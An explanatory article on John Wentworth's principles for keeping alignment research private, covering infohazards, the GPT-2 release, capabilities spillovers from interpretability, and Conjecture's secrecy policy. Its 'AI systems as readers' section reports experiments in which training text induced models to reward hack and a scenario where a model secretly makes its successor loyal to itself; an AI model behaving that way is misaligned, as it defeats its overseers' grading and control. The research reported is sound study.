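# John Wentworth's Principles of Privacy for Alignment Research

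## Why alignment researchers might withhold their findings

John Wentworth's principles of privacy for alignment research are rules of thumb for deciding when AI safety researchers should keep their findings private. Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, posted them on 27 July 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites that host much of the discussion of AI risk. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Capabilities research tries to increase what those systems can do. The people in this debate worry most that someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, before anyone knows how to align it.

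Alignment research overlaps with capabilities research. To predict what goals a system will end up with, you need to understand how it learns, plans and represents the world, and that understanding also helps people build stronger systems. Suppose a researcher finds a way for a neural network to recognize inputs unlike anything in its training data. That helps with safety, because the system can stop and hand the unusual case to a person, but it also makes a better product, which many companies would want. A gain in capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety research is called a capabilities externality.

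Alignment research that also speeds up AGI can do more harm than good, because alignment needs to be solved before AGI arrives. Suppose alignment needs twenty more years of work and AGI needs twenty-one. A result that takes one year off alignment and three off AGI would make AGI arrive a year before alignment is solved instead of a year after, even though it was honest safety work. Deciding whether to publish is hard in good part because nobody knows the real numbers.

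Uncertainty of this sort seems to favor waiting. A researcher can release a result later but can never take it back, as the law professor Rebecca Crootof pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). She also noted that almost any result might turn out to be dangerous, so a strict rule of caution would stop researchers from publishing useful work along with harmful work.

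### Infohazards and exfohazards

A dangerous finding is usually called an "infohazard," short for "information hazard." The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as the risk created when true information spreads, or might spread, and could either do damage directly or help somebody else do it.

Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the kind of information shared. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be hazardous, even without details. The idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission may be all that a capable physicist needs, and so may the news that somebody has done it. Alignment theorists mostly produce ideas, so they should worry about this category. Bostrom also described attention hazards, which arise when someone draws attention to something already public and so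 shows an adversary which of countless options to look at.

Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire by drawing attention to it. His example was Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He did not try to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of open knowledge, so a researcher could accept all his categories and still publish everything.

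Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, thought "infohazard" was the wrong word for findings like these. He explained why in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, posted on 15 July 2022, twelve days before Wentworth's essay. A spoiler harms the person who hears it, and someone halfway through the novel might pay a penny to avoid it. But if there were a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials, the average person would lose nothing by learning it and might even profit by selling it, while society as a whole would rather nobody knew.

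Yudkowsky wanted to keep "infohazard" for information that hurts whoever learns it, such as the spoiler. That use had given the word "strange and mystical connotations," and he did not want them attached to the much more mundane kind of information that is useful to the person who has it and bad for everyone else, such as the nuclear recipe. He first favored calling this second kind a "sociohazard," then an "outfohazard," which a reader suggested. His mind kept turning that into "exfohazard," so he recommended that instead. In his terms, an alignment result that speeds up AGI is an exfohazard.

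Bostrom's definition of "infohazard" deliberately covers both information that harms the knower and information that harms others, and his list includes spoilers. A later commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that people in biodefense use the word in this broad sense, that the narrow sense is rare, and that Bostrom should get to keep his term. The same commenter had once proposed "cognitohazard" for information that harms the knower, but it had not caught on. In *What are information hazards?* (2020), MichaelA could find no established term for this narrower class. Usage has remained mixed. LessWrong's *Information Hazards*, an index of posts on the subject, lists titles with the newer "exfohazard" from 2022, 2023 and 2025, but also many that kept the older term, including the secrecy policy that the AI safety company Conjecture published two weeks after Yudkowsky's complaint.

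### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

Mainstream AI researchers had already fought over publication by then, for a different reason. The field expects people to share their advances, but in February 2019 OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would hold back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The lab feared "malicious applications," such as fake news and automated abuse. It released a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues recounted in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Academic language researchers mostly reacted badly, and some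 critics suggested the name "ClosedAI." Jeremy Howard, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), reported complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no good reason to withhold it.

During OpenAI's nine-month staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but nobody carrying it out. They attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of OpenAI's announcement. If they were right, the company's warning was itself a small attention hazard. The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence about whether the delay helped, because their monitoring could not rule out work by governments or skilled criminals, and nobody can know what would have happened after an immediate release. The delay did not stop others from rebuilding the model. Two master's students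 at Brown University did so and published their version, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also rebuilt it but decided not to publish. OpenAI's own researchers conceded that obscurity could no longer protect a model they had already described publicly. A model's weights can also leak during a staged release. When Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked within 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

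Both sides in the GPT-2 debate had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the software flaws they find. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether those arguments apply to AI. Their framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication therefore helps attackers most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone," skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. The help to defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on how many people will work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to spread.

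Disclosing software flaws does well on this test because programmers can often write a patch in weeks and send it to everyone over the internet. AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are much harder to change. For example, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software update can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in "a significant fraction of cases." They did not weigh the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion is not by itself an argument for secrecy.

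Applying the same framework to alignment research changes who is likely to cause harm and who is likely to prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe confined their main analysis to people who cause harm on purpose, and dealt with careless users in an appendix. For alignment researchers, careless users are the central case. They worry about criminals and hostile governments, but also about an ordinary AI company that reads a published result, uses it as intended, builds a more powerful system and loses control of it. Large technology companies were likely defenders in the misuse debate because they had the staff and money to protect their platforms, but alignment researchers see companies with that much talent as the ones most likely to build a dangerous system.

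What is worth hiding also depends on whom you are worried about. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that a model's weights are most useful to people who can't afford to train their own, while a scientific insight is most useful to highly capable groups that had nearly reached it themselves. OpenAI withheld the weights but described the model, which makes sense if you are worried about spammers but does almost nothing to stop a rival laboratory with its own engineers and computers, because that laboratory mainly wants the idea.

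Researchers often excuse a risky publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and this advice applies here too.

### Kosoy's call for a shared policy

Alignment researchers had no agreed policy on which results to publish and what to do with the rest. In *Needed*, a short LessWrong post of 21 September, Vanessa Kosoy (2020) asked them to work one out. It seemed unreasonable to her to expect each researcher to settle this alone, since a good answer takes knowledge of how science progresses as well as knowledge of AI. Organizations might have internal rules, but as far as she knew they did not share or coordinate them. Rules that are sensible individually can also produce bad results together. Kosoy mentioned bad Nash equilibria, in which nobody can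 do better by changing course alone even though everyone would do better if they all changed together.

She asked what criteria researchers should use to decide whether to withhold a result, and whom they can ask for advice. She also left open whether they should show a dangerous-looking result to a small circle, and which one, and whether they should run some kinds of experiments in secret. She wanted precautions for testing new algorithms, such as limits on computing power, that would be stricter for algorithms that might be more capable. She thought researchers should usually avoid starting work they would have to hide, though sometimes the danger only shows up later. She allowed that some results are worth publishing even if they bring AGI closer, because they improve the odds that it goes well.

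The most useful idea in the post is a distinction between two periods. In what Kosoy called the midgame, no single group is likely to get all the way to safe AGI by itself, so the work is collective and researchers should expect to publish most results. In the endgame, one group might be able to complete the remaining work alone, and the incentives for secrecy grow stronger. How much to withhold therefore depends largely on which period the field is in. One commenter thought the field might be further along than Kosoy supposed, because after OpenAI released GPT-3 that year, a much larger successor to GPT-2, it no longer seemed so unlikely that a single group could reach AGI, safe or otherwise.

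Another commenter doubted that anyone could write a policy in advance, since new insights are unpredictable, and suggested talking to a few senior colleagues case by case. The same person brought up Howard Morland, an activist who pieced together much of the design of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s from public sources, including an encyclopedia. The US Department of Energy went to court to stop his article, and readers took the lawsuit as a sign that he was at least partly right. The commenter concluded that a secret is safest when nobody suspects there is one. AI theory produces more papers than anyone can read, so a slightly worrying result could go unnoticed if the researcher published it in the ordinary way, or under a pseudonym, and did not advertise it. Wentworth later built on much the same idea. Someone replied that software that compares writing styles might one day identify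 a pseudonymous author, which would draw the attention the author had tried to avoid.

The sharpest disagreement was over who should have a say in the guidelines. A commenter argued that guidelines from outside make people defensive about their work, and that the AI safety community would be unwise to decide what to withhold without input from the wider field, whose work was a big part of the subject. Kosoy replied that she was talking about guidelines for her own research, which other alignment researchers might also want. She said the wider AI community did not share her assumptions about risk. She believed most of what it did was "actively harmful," and its members were the very people she wanted to withhold things from. She considered persuading them to accept their own guidelines a separate job for somebody else.

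Kosoy is right that you can't ask people to approve a secret you are keeping from them. But the commenter's worry still stands, because a small group that decides in private what is too dangerous to share has no outsiders to tell it when it is wrong. Another commenter observed that authors who disliked a policy would just publish elsewhere, and preferred to speak of "guidance, options, and resources." Kosoy agreed that the scheme would have to be voluntary. At most, people who pledged to follow it might earn a little more trust, and with it access to some unpublished work.

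She had said at the outset that she wanted to start a debate and did not presume to have good answers. Almost two years later, Wentworth still had not seen a discussion of the topic he found adequate. He gave that as part of his reason for posting his own principles, said he did not much trust his judgment on security, and asked readers to argue with him.

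## Wentworth's three levels of privacy

Wentworth researches agency and abstraction. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he explained that he mostly wants to know which features of the world very different minds would all come to use as concepts. The energy of a box of gas is a simple example. The molecules collide so chaotically that any small uncertainty about them soon makes everything but the total energy nearly useless for prediction. A person and a superintelligent machine would therefore both think about the gas in terms of its energy. If something similar holds for trees and people, researchers might be able to find a useful concept inside an AI's network and rewrite the system's goals in terms of it.

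Alignment research could also help people build stronger AI, so Wentworth has to decide what to share. In his 2022 post, he described three levels of privacy. He thinks most theory is obscure enough to need no other protection, researchers should keep results that are directly useful for AI capabilities to themselves, and a very few results should be protected from spies.

### Obscurity as the default

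"By default, nobody cares," Wentworth wrote. By his account, the median paper gets roughly zero citations, excluding self-citations, and most people who cite a paper haven't read all of it. The median number of people who go to any trouble to use a result is zero. He also compared the spread of ideas to an epidemic. An idea's reproduction rate is usually below one, meaning each person who picks it up passes it on to fewer than one other person on average, so it dies out. A researcher who wants privacy can therefore usually get it by doing nothing. Wentworth offered no data for these claims, though they will match the experience of many people who have published a paper.

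Wentworth argues that AI engineers would ignore even alignment theory that could help them because of the theory-practice gap. Most theoretical ideas, including most of those that sound good to intelligent people, do very little in practice. The ideas that do work usually take months of effort, often further insights, and sometimes components that don't exist yet. The gap slows down anyone who tries to apply an idea. It also discourages people from trying, because engineers know the odds and sensibly wait for evidence that something works. Machine learning has an especially large number of clever ideas that fail, so its practitioners are especially quick to ignore theory.

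A flashy demo ends this protection because it shows everyone that somebody has already done the months of work and that the idea is ready to use. Reputation can end it too, since people will read the untested ideas of someone with high status or a record of interesting work.

Wentworth concluded that theoretical researchers mostly shouldn't worry about privacy as long as they publish no flashy demos, have little name recognition outside alignment, and do work that won't immediately or directly advance capabilities by a lot. The first two conditions keep the readership small, and the third limits what those readers can do with the work.

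Suppose a little-known researcher proves a theorem about which concepts a neural network will learn from its surroundings. The proof is forty pages long and contains no algorithm. An engineer who found it would have to guess which part mattered, turn that part into code and test whether the code did anything. Under Wentworth's conditions, the researcher can post the theorem on a public forum.

Wentworth admitted two weaknesses in relying on obscurity. One is that the researcher has to stay obscure. Old posts remain online, so someone who becomes famous five years later, or releases an impressive demo, draws new readers to work that was safe only because nobody had looked at it. Researchers who depend on obscurity must therefore "precommit to remain uninteresting" until they are confident that their earlier work is harmless. If their later work is visibly interesting, they may have to keep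 that work secret instead. Wentworth thought this was a modest sacrifice, because most early theory will turn out never to have mattered for capabilities, and the commitment is a burden mainly when it did matter. But a researcher whose early work turns out to be important will also have the most to gain from fame, so the commitment becomes hard to keep in the cases where breaking it would do damage.

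The other weakness of obscurity is that no password or agreement prevents a capable reader who takes an interest from using the result. Wentworth accepted this risk for theory with remote implications. Some commenters did not, arguing that pioneers looking for the right ideas would find them anyway, or that many harmless publications could add up to a dangerous one. Another thought that alignment work can't help anybody if nobody notices it.

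### Results that people could use at once

Now suppose the researcher also notices that the theorem implies most of the calculations in training are wasted, and that twenty lines of code can remove them, making networks train ten times faster. The proof hasn't changed, but a reader can now benefit from it in an afternoon instead of months.

Wentworth thought even the few people who would read it were too many here, since one of them might try the code, see the gain and "run off to produce a flashy demo." He wanted nobody to try results like this publicly, so his policy was to leave them unpublished and possibly tell nobody at all, depending on how immediate and direct the gain looked.

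Wentworth did not think a faster training method called for elaborate security. It would add to capabilities at the margin but wouldn't produce AGI by itself, so it would be no disaster if a government surveillance program read his Google Docs. Spy agencies also presumably don't publish what they steal. However, an agency could quietly give the method to a domestic company, which would then build stronger systems with it.

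### Spies

In its most dangerous version, the theorem amounts to a recipe that a government with a large data center could follow to build AGI within months, with little further research. Theft would then be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if the thief never told anyone.

Wentworth thought researchers need extreme precautions only when both an adversary is plausibly likely to pay attention and the research allows an immediate, direct and very large gain in capabilities, with no significant gap between theory and practice. He hoped this would be rare. In 2022 he doubted that any spy agency had a world-class machine learning lab, and he expected even an agency with one to ignore most research for the same reasons everyone else does. Spying is also expensive, and a random theorist's notes are presumably not worth the time it would take to read them.

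One commenter agreed that government spies were an unlikely threat, but could still imagine an adversary using AI to search old blog posts once an alignment group had built a working prototype. Language models can now read technical notes cheaply, so cost is now the weakest of Wentworth's reasons for not worrying.

Requiring both conditions means, oddly, that an unknown researcher with the recipe for AGI would only need to keep quiet, because no adversary is likely to be looking. But the researcher can't tell whether an agency has taken an interest, and nobody could undo a wrong guess. It seems safer to take further precautions whenever a result is that important, no matter who found it. Such results should be so rare that this would add very little work for the field.

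Wentworth gave no advice on keeping a secret from a government, because he didn't think he was very good at "this kind of paranoia."

### When other people have the idea too

A researcher who keeps an idea quiet may not be the only person who has it. Suppose ten people independently discover the faster training method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is about 65%. Wentworth described this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse. People differ in how large they think a risk is and how much risk they will tolerate, so the person with an unusually low estimate and an unusually high tolerance decides for everyone.

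He added that the curse only applies to ideas that many people have, and those probably can't stay secret for long anyway. That is fair for ten people who have never met, but with three people the chance of a leak in the same example is still 27%, and they might well keep the secret if they knew about one another and talked first. So the curse is most worth worrying about when only a handful of people share an idea.

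If an idea has already come up in public, Wentworth thought it was probably fine to discuss it again. One more mention adds little, and an idea that hasn't spread by now is probably not the kind that does. He made an exception for people with a very large following. The exception matters because of attention hazards, where publicity leads people to act on an idea that was already available. For example, poisoning Tylenol capsules was feasible for a long time, but people suddenly started doing it when the news publicized it.

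Colleagues can be dangerous as well. Nobody has a way to tell safe programs from dangerous ones, and Wentworth saw no reason to think alignment researchers were meaningfully better at it than anyone else. Few of them are careful about the scripts they run day to day, and he said he certainly wasn't. A trusted friend might therefore "push the run button" on something that should never run. Trust works better if the only aim is to stop an idea from spreading publicly, because people who share private information damage their reputations.

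Sharing an idea privately only works if you can tell who keeps secrets. At a LessWrong event, Wentworth asked a speaker how you could trust people who say they have kept secrets before, since a big part of a secret is the fact that it exists. The speaker suggested agreeing on what secrecy means before any particular secret comes up. By default, the speaker promised friends only a little effort to keep a secret's reproduction rate below one, and treated anything stricter as a favor. A researcher with the faster training method would need that stricter secrecy.

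### Results that help both sides

Wentworth thought most research is obviously much more relevant to alignment than to capabilities, or the other way around, and that researchers should choose their level of privacy on that basis. He saw little point in looking for indirect ways that a clear alignment result might help capabilities, or that a clear capabilities result might help alignment.

Some results help both alignment and capabilities. A commenter brought up the rule of thumb that such research is good if its ratio of alignment to capabilities is better than the average for all current research. Much current research, such as work on hardware, only advances capabilities, so almost anything that also helps alignment would pass. Someone replied that a better ratio "just isn't a sufficient condition to not die."

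A simple model from the comments helps show when the rule works. In the model, AGI arrives once the world has done *C* units of capabilities research, and it is aligned only if the world has done *A* units of alignment research by then. Other people produce *r* units of alignment research for every unit of capabilities research. A paper contributes *a* units of alignment and *c* units of capabilities, so everyone else produces the remaining *C − c* units of capabilities. The total alignment research when AGI arrives is *r(C − c) + a*, compared with *rC* without the paper. The paper helps if *a/c* is greater than *r*, which is the rule of thumb.

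Suppose AGI needs 100 units of capabilities, other people produce 0.1 units of alignment for each unit of capabilities, and the paper adds 1 unit of alignment and 5 of capabilities. Publishing raises the alignment total from 10 to 10.5. This saves the world if alignment needs between 10 and 10.5 units, but makes no difference if it needs 50.

The verdict also depends on what you are unsure about. Suppose you know that alignment needs 50 units but don't know how the rest of the world will divide its effort. Before the paper, other people had to produce at least 0.5 units of alignment per unit of capabilities. Afterward they have to produce 49 units of alignment in the time it takes to produce 95 of capabilities, or about 0.52 units per unit, so the same paper has made success harder. Under this kind of uncertainty, a paper helps only if it completes a larger share of the remaining alignment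 work than of the remaining capabilities work, and this one completes 2% of the former and 5% of the latter.

The commenter who proposed the model called its main assumption dubious, since research doesn't really accumulate in interchangeable units. Nobody knows the numbers either. Still, the example is a good reason not to publish work just because it is "better than average".

### Testing in private

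Wentworth expected most secrecy to be temporary. Most ideas won't affect capabilities dramatically, so a researcher usually has to stay quiet only long enough to test an idea on a limited problem and see whether it is useful in the short term.

The commenter who raised the ratio rule also asked about a method for making a neural network recognize unfamiliar inputs. The commenter wanted to know whether the inventor should run a big, flashy demo on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, to see whether the method scales up, "and then tell no one."

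Wentworth's principles don't forbid a private demo, because a demo that nobody sees draws no attention. But a small test may not show whether the method scales, and a large one produces evidence that would make engineers want to use it. Applied strictly, the principles let the inventor publish a method that fails the test, but if the method works and greatly improves capabilities, the inventor should keep it private, which also keeps its safety benefit from everyone else. Skipping the test is no better, because the inventor then doesn't know what they are publishing.

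The inventor of this method can probably avoid the problem. The method may improve products without bringing AGI much closer, in which case the inventor could test it privately and publish a plain description without the impressive pictures. This wouldn't work for the faster training method, because any honest account of the test would draw attention to the gain.

### Wentworth's practice since 2022

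Wentworth had asked for criticism, and in the comments he conceded some points about how well obscurity protects against pioneers. His yearly research updates don't discuss the three levels again, but they contain some evidence of how he has applied them.

The clearest case of withholding is in a comment on *The Plan* (2022), Wentworth's end-of-year update. He guessed that deep learning was about one breakthrough away from human-level AGI. He expected the breakthrough to be as large as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, but quite a bit harder to find. He would not say why, because spelling out the technical hurdles was "exactly the sort of thing which potentially accelerates the shift." Applying the "keep it to yourself" level to a list of obstacles is stricter than his post requires for most theory, but reasonable, since a short list of what to work on next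 is much easier to use than a forty-page proof.

Wentworth has been less careful to avoid attention in other ways. In *The Plan*, he wrote that he hoped to draw complex systems researchers into working on abstraction by publishing a paper for them, a strange goal for someone who relies on being little known outside alignment for his privacy. He also mentioned a couple of experiments he hadn't written up, but only because he had spent his time on other things.

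He has also wanted to release products. *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a published dialogue, grew out of a grant application in which, as the evaluator paraphrased it, he proposed more research on abstraction and perhaps some products to test his hypotheses. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he reported that he and his collaborator David Lorell were trying out their theory on an image generator and, if it worked, would probably turn it into a simple product to get "proper market feedback." His reason is sound, because a theorist who never tries anything on real systems can drift far from reality without noticing. But a working product is also a demo to its customers, so releasing one conflicts directly with his condition about flashy demos.

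The conflict has stayed hypothetical for the image editor, which did not work very well. Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months on it around the start of 2024 and came to regard the project as a major mistake. They also spent several weeks applying the theory to fluids, hoping to build a simulator that would make today's obsolete, but had nothing notable to report by the end of 2024. Wentworth's principles allow demos once a researcher is confident that the earlier theory is harmless. Wentworth may have reached that point, but he didn't say so in these updates.

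*The Plan − 2025 Update*, posted on 31 December 2025, sets out Wentworth's main results on abstraction and the problems he thinks come next. One is how to work out the high-level laws of a system, such as the laws of gases or circuits, from its low-level details. Another is how patterns in the world come to be represented inside a neural network. He published this list of obstacles to a theory of abstraction even though he had refused in 2022 to list the obstacles to human-level AI. His principles permit this as long as the theory is still far from practical use. But he also believes that this kind of understanding naturally leads to stronger AI, so the safety of publishing the list depends on how far the theory is from practical use.

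## The case for more secrecy

Obscurity protects theory from people who aren't looking for it. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth's post that he was more worried about the pioneers who are looking, the few people who start work on the next big idea in AI long before it arrives. They recognize an important insight when they see one, and they search in places most people ignore. Byrnes didn't much care about the many machine learning practitioners who follow whatever is popular or immediately useful.

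Byrnes compared AI progress to a race to build the fastest man-made object. The record holder is a train, and the newspapers are full of stories about a competitor's better train. Someone who wants to build the first rocket is stuck for lack of heat-resistant tiles, so they skip the train news and read everything on tiles, however obscure. Even if a paper on tiles might have only ten readers, the rocket builder will be one of them.

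Wentworth largely accepted this. He already expected AGI to come from pioneers. There is so little technical work on abstraction that a pioneer looking for some could plausibly find his. That person would need only a few days of attention, and no demo, to see its value. He had hoped that such a person would also come across the arguments about alignment along the way. Byrnes answered that he takes insights from people like Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker while ignoring what they say about alignment, and that other people could read him the same way.

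If the objection is right, Wentworth's three conditions for publishing give much less protection. Avoiding demos and fame only keeps away readers who rely on them to decide what to read. His remaining condition, that the work has no large and immediate use, still helps, because even a pioneer has to cross the gap between theory and practice.

Byrnes's ideal policy was to work out the whole route to AGI in secret, then withhold everything on that route, whether or not it has any immediate use. He admitted that this would be hard to do. The researcher would also have to learn the most dangerous secret in the field to decide which smaller ones to keep.

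### What capabilities researchers took from induction heads

The main evidence that pioneers do this comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, described induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the model has just read "Ada" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next. The researchers suggested, on evidence they called preliminary and indirect, that these heads might account for most of a large model's ability to learn from the text it is given. They wanted to understand existing models and did not present a better one.

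Other people were trying to replace the transformer. Its attention mechanism compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. State space models need less computation because they read in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, but they were worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used the induction heads research to find out why. Small models were given a string of symbols in which a special marker appeared once, then shown the marker again and asked what had followed it the first time. An attention model scored 100%, and two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. On a similar test with several pairs to remember, the scores were 100%, 86% and 78%.

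Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular event and comparing words across a text. They designed a new layer, H3, that had both, and it scored 100% and 99.8%. On ordinary web text, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0, against 24.0 for the better of the two older models and 20.6 for a transformer. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. A hybrid that kept two attention layers scored 19.6, beating the transformer, and hybrids of this kind could generate text 2.4 times faster.

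Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, similarly used induction and recall tasks to work out which properties of attention a more efficient substitute needs. Their model matched a transformer of 335 million parameters with 20% less computation in training. On texts of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), their substitute ran 100 times faster than a highly optimized version of attention. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post on the two papers, quotes the Hyena team's acknowledgment of "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding" of transformers.

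Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan reported in 2023 that researchers on two such papers had confirmed that the induction heads work was a core motivation. They knew of very few other capability gains from interpreting particular networks. Even in these cases, it is hard to say how much Anthropic's work mattered. Researchers had long tested models on toy problems, and Fu and colleagues took their second test from older work. Someone might have built H3 anyway, perhaps a little later.

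This line of work has also scaled to large models, which you could have doubted in 2023 because most clever changes to neural networks stop helping as the networks grow. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) built a state space model whose input determines what it keeps in memory, and they cited induction heads as one of the tasks that guided their design. Mamba generated text five times faster than transformers of similar size, and a version with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice as big. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models made mostly of Mamba-2 layers, which succeeded Mamba's, and layers that use only part of the network for each word, with a few attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extended the design to 550 billion parameters, though Anthropic deserves less of the credit at each step.

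Christopher Potts of Stanford gave more examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He wrote that interpretability had led to better state space models, better image models, and better ways of steering language models from the inside, and he thought the list could be very long. He was defending the field against people who call it useless, so he had reason to count generously. But he also conceded that interpretability had not yet come close to making AI safer. Someone who favors secrecy could cite both points as evidence that interpretability has helped capabilities first.

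Anthropic was already well known, so the case doesn't show whether pioneers would have found the same result on an unknown researcher's blog. It is better evidence about demos, because researchers who wanted a cheaper language model turned a description of how existing models work into a test for model designs within the year.

### Publishing a dangerous advance in pieces

Nobody checking the induction heads paper for danger could have foreseen NVIDIA's models. A commenter on Wentworth's post thought his default would make such failures routine. A researcher who follows it judges each result separately and posts the ones with no obvious use, which are about 95% of them. Eventually a new insight combines with the earlier work into something that would clearly advance capabilities. The researcher keeps this insight secret, but 95% of the advance is already public, and anyone who looks at it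 in the right way can supply the rest and post it without thinking.

Wentworth doubted that the published part would help other people much. He guessed that publishing 95% of the insights needed for an advance would shorten the average time before anyone outside his circle put it into practice by maybe 10%. Publishing all of them without a flashy demo would shorten it by maybe 20%. He compared the research to a software library that is 95% complete, which he said nobody uses. A programmer who needs what it does will probably start from scratch.

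Suppose the advance is the last one needed for AGI, and the rest of the world would otherwise take ten years to make it. On Wentworth's figures, publishing 95% of the insights cuts the wait to nine years, and publishing everything cuts it to eight. Keeping the last piece secret therefore delays AGI by a year compared with publishing everything, but the harmless-looking papers still bring it a year closer. If alignment needs nine and a half years, AGI then arrives before alignment is solved, unless the same papers also shorten alignment work by more than six months.

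Wentworth had no data behind these percentages, and an average can hide a bad case. Publishing would also shorten the wait for AGI by 10% on average if there were a one-in-five chance that a pioneer would find the papers and halve the wait, bringing AGI five years closer, and no effect otherwise.

Wentworth conceded the core of the objection, that his work is most likely to be useful for capabilities in the same worlds where it is useful for alignment. He is therefore most likely to regret publishing in the cases where he might otherwise have succeeded. This weakens the argument that publishing is safe because a theory will probably turn out to be useless. A given theory may well have a 90% chance of being useless, but publishing it would then do little harm or good, so the researcher should decide as if the theory works.

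### AI systems as readers

Human readers ignore most research because they are short of time. In 2022 a commenter who mostly agreed with Wentworth pointed out that a future AI system won't have this limit, because it can read everything in its training data. The commenter thought alignment texts would usually help by making AI systems better at alignment research relative to capabilities research, but that some might also teach a system how to deceive people.

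One commenter replied that training data was "a very small lever," because a system capable of taking over the world could think of the same ideas itself, and a small amount of text wouldn't change a strong motive. Another thought the texts might matter at an intermediate stage, when a system is smart enough to interfere with its own training but not smart enough to see how that could go wrong.

Researchers have since tested whether writing about AI changes how AI behaves. In early 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents claiming that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, often gets high scores by cheating, for example by exploiting flaws in the code that grades it. The documents contained no demonstrations of cheating, yet the largest model cheated about twice as often on their tests. Documents claiming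 that Claude never cheats had the opposite effect. However, the experiment used up to 150 million tokens of text, far more than a few researchers could write about one danger, and Anthropic's usual later training removed the increase.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only what the training text contained about AI. They gave each model thousands of situations with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any later training. The researchers wrote extra documents to match the article-based questions but not the textbook-based ones.

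| Training text | Article-based questions | Textbook-based questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

These differences are too large to call the effect very small, at least in models of this size. But they are weak support for hiding alignment research. The filter removed news and science fiction about AI as well as researchers' writing, so nobody knows how much of the drop from 45% to 31% came from removing the researchers' writing. The extra documents about misaligned AI made no difference on the textbook-based questions. After the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model trained on those documents made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Adding good examples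 worked much better than removing bad ones, and developers can add them without asking anyone to stop publishing.

AI agents that do research are a bigger problem for Wentworth's argument. He relied on engineers ignoring most theory because each idea takes months to try and probably won't work. An agent that can search the literature, write code and run experiments makes trying an idea much less work, so a company needs less evidence before trying one. It could give an agent a forty-page proof and ask for ten possible algorithms. Most would fail, and testing them at scale would still cost money, but no person would need to find the proof interesting first. Alignment researchers can use the same agents, so the net effect isn't obvious, but a researcher who posts theory today should expect an agent to read it closely.

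### Rules for keeping research private

Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its internal secrecy policy on 29 July 2022, two days after Wentworth's post. Wentworth had given feedback on it. Under the policy, staff label every project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Members of specified groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another alignment organization, may know about a private one. A coordinator knows all the secrets and settles doubtful cases. The coordinator was Connor Leahy, the company's chief executive, who had rebuilt GPT-2 as a student and decided not to publish it.

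The company limited access even among its own staff because a secret is more likely to leak as more people know it. Suppose each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets. The chance that all 30 do is 0.95^30, or about 21%. It rises to 74% if each person is 99% reliable and falls to 4% if each is 90% reliable. If the company told only five people, each 95% reliable, the chance would be 77%. These figures assume that one person's leak doesn't make another's more likely.

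Conjecture was much more cautious than Wentworth about theory. Any new project that might conceivably lead to capabilities progress was supposed to start out secret. A private project could become public only if all its members agreed and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved. The company was considering Wentworth as one of those outsiders.

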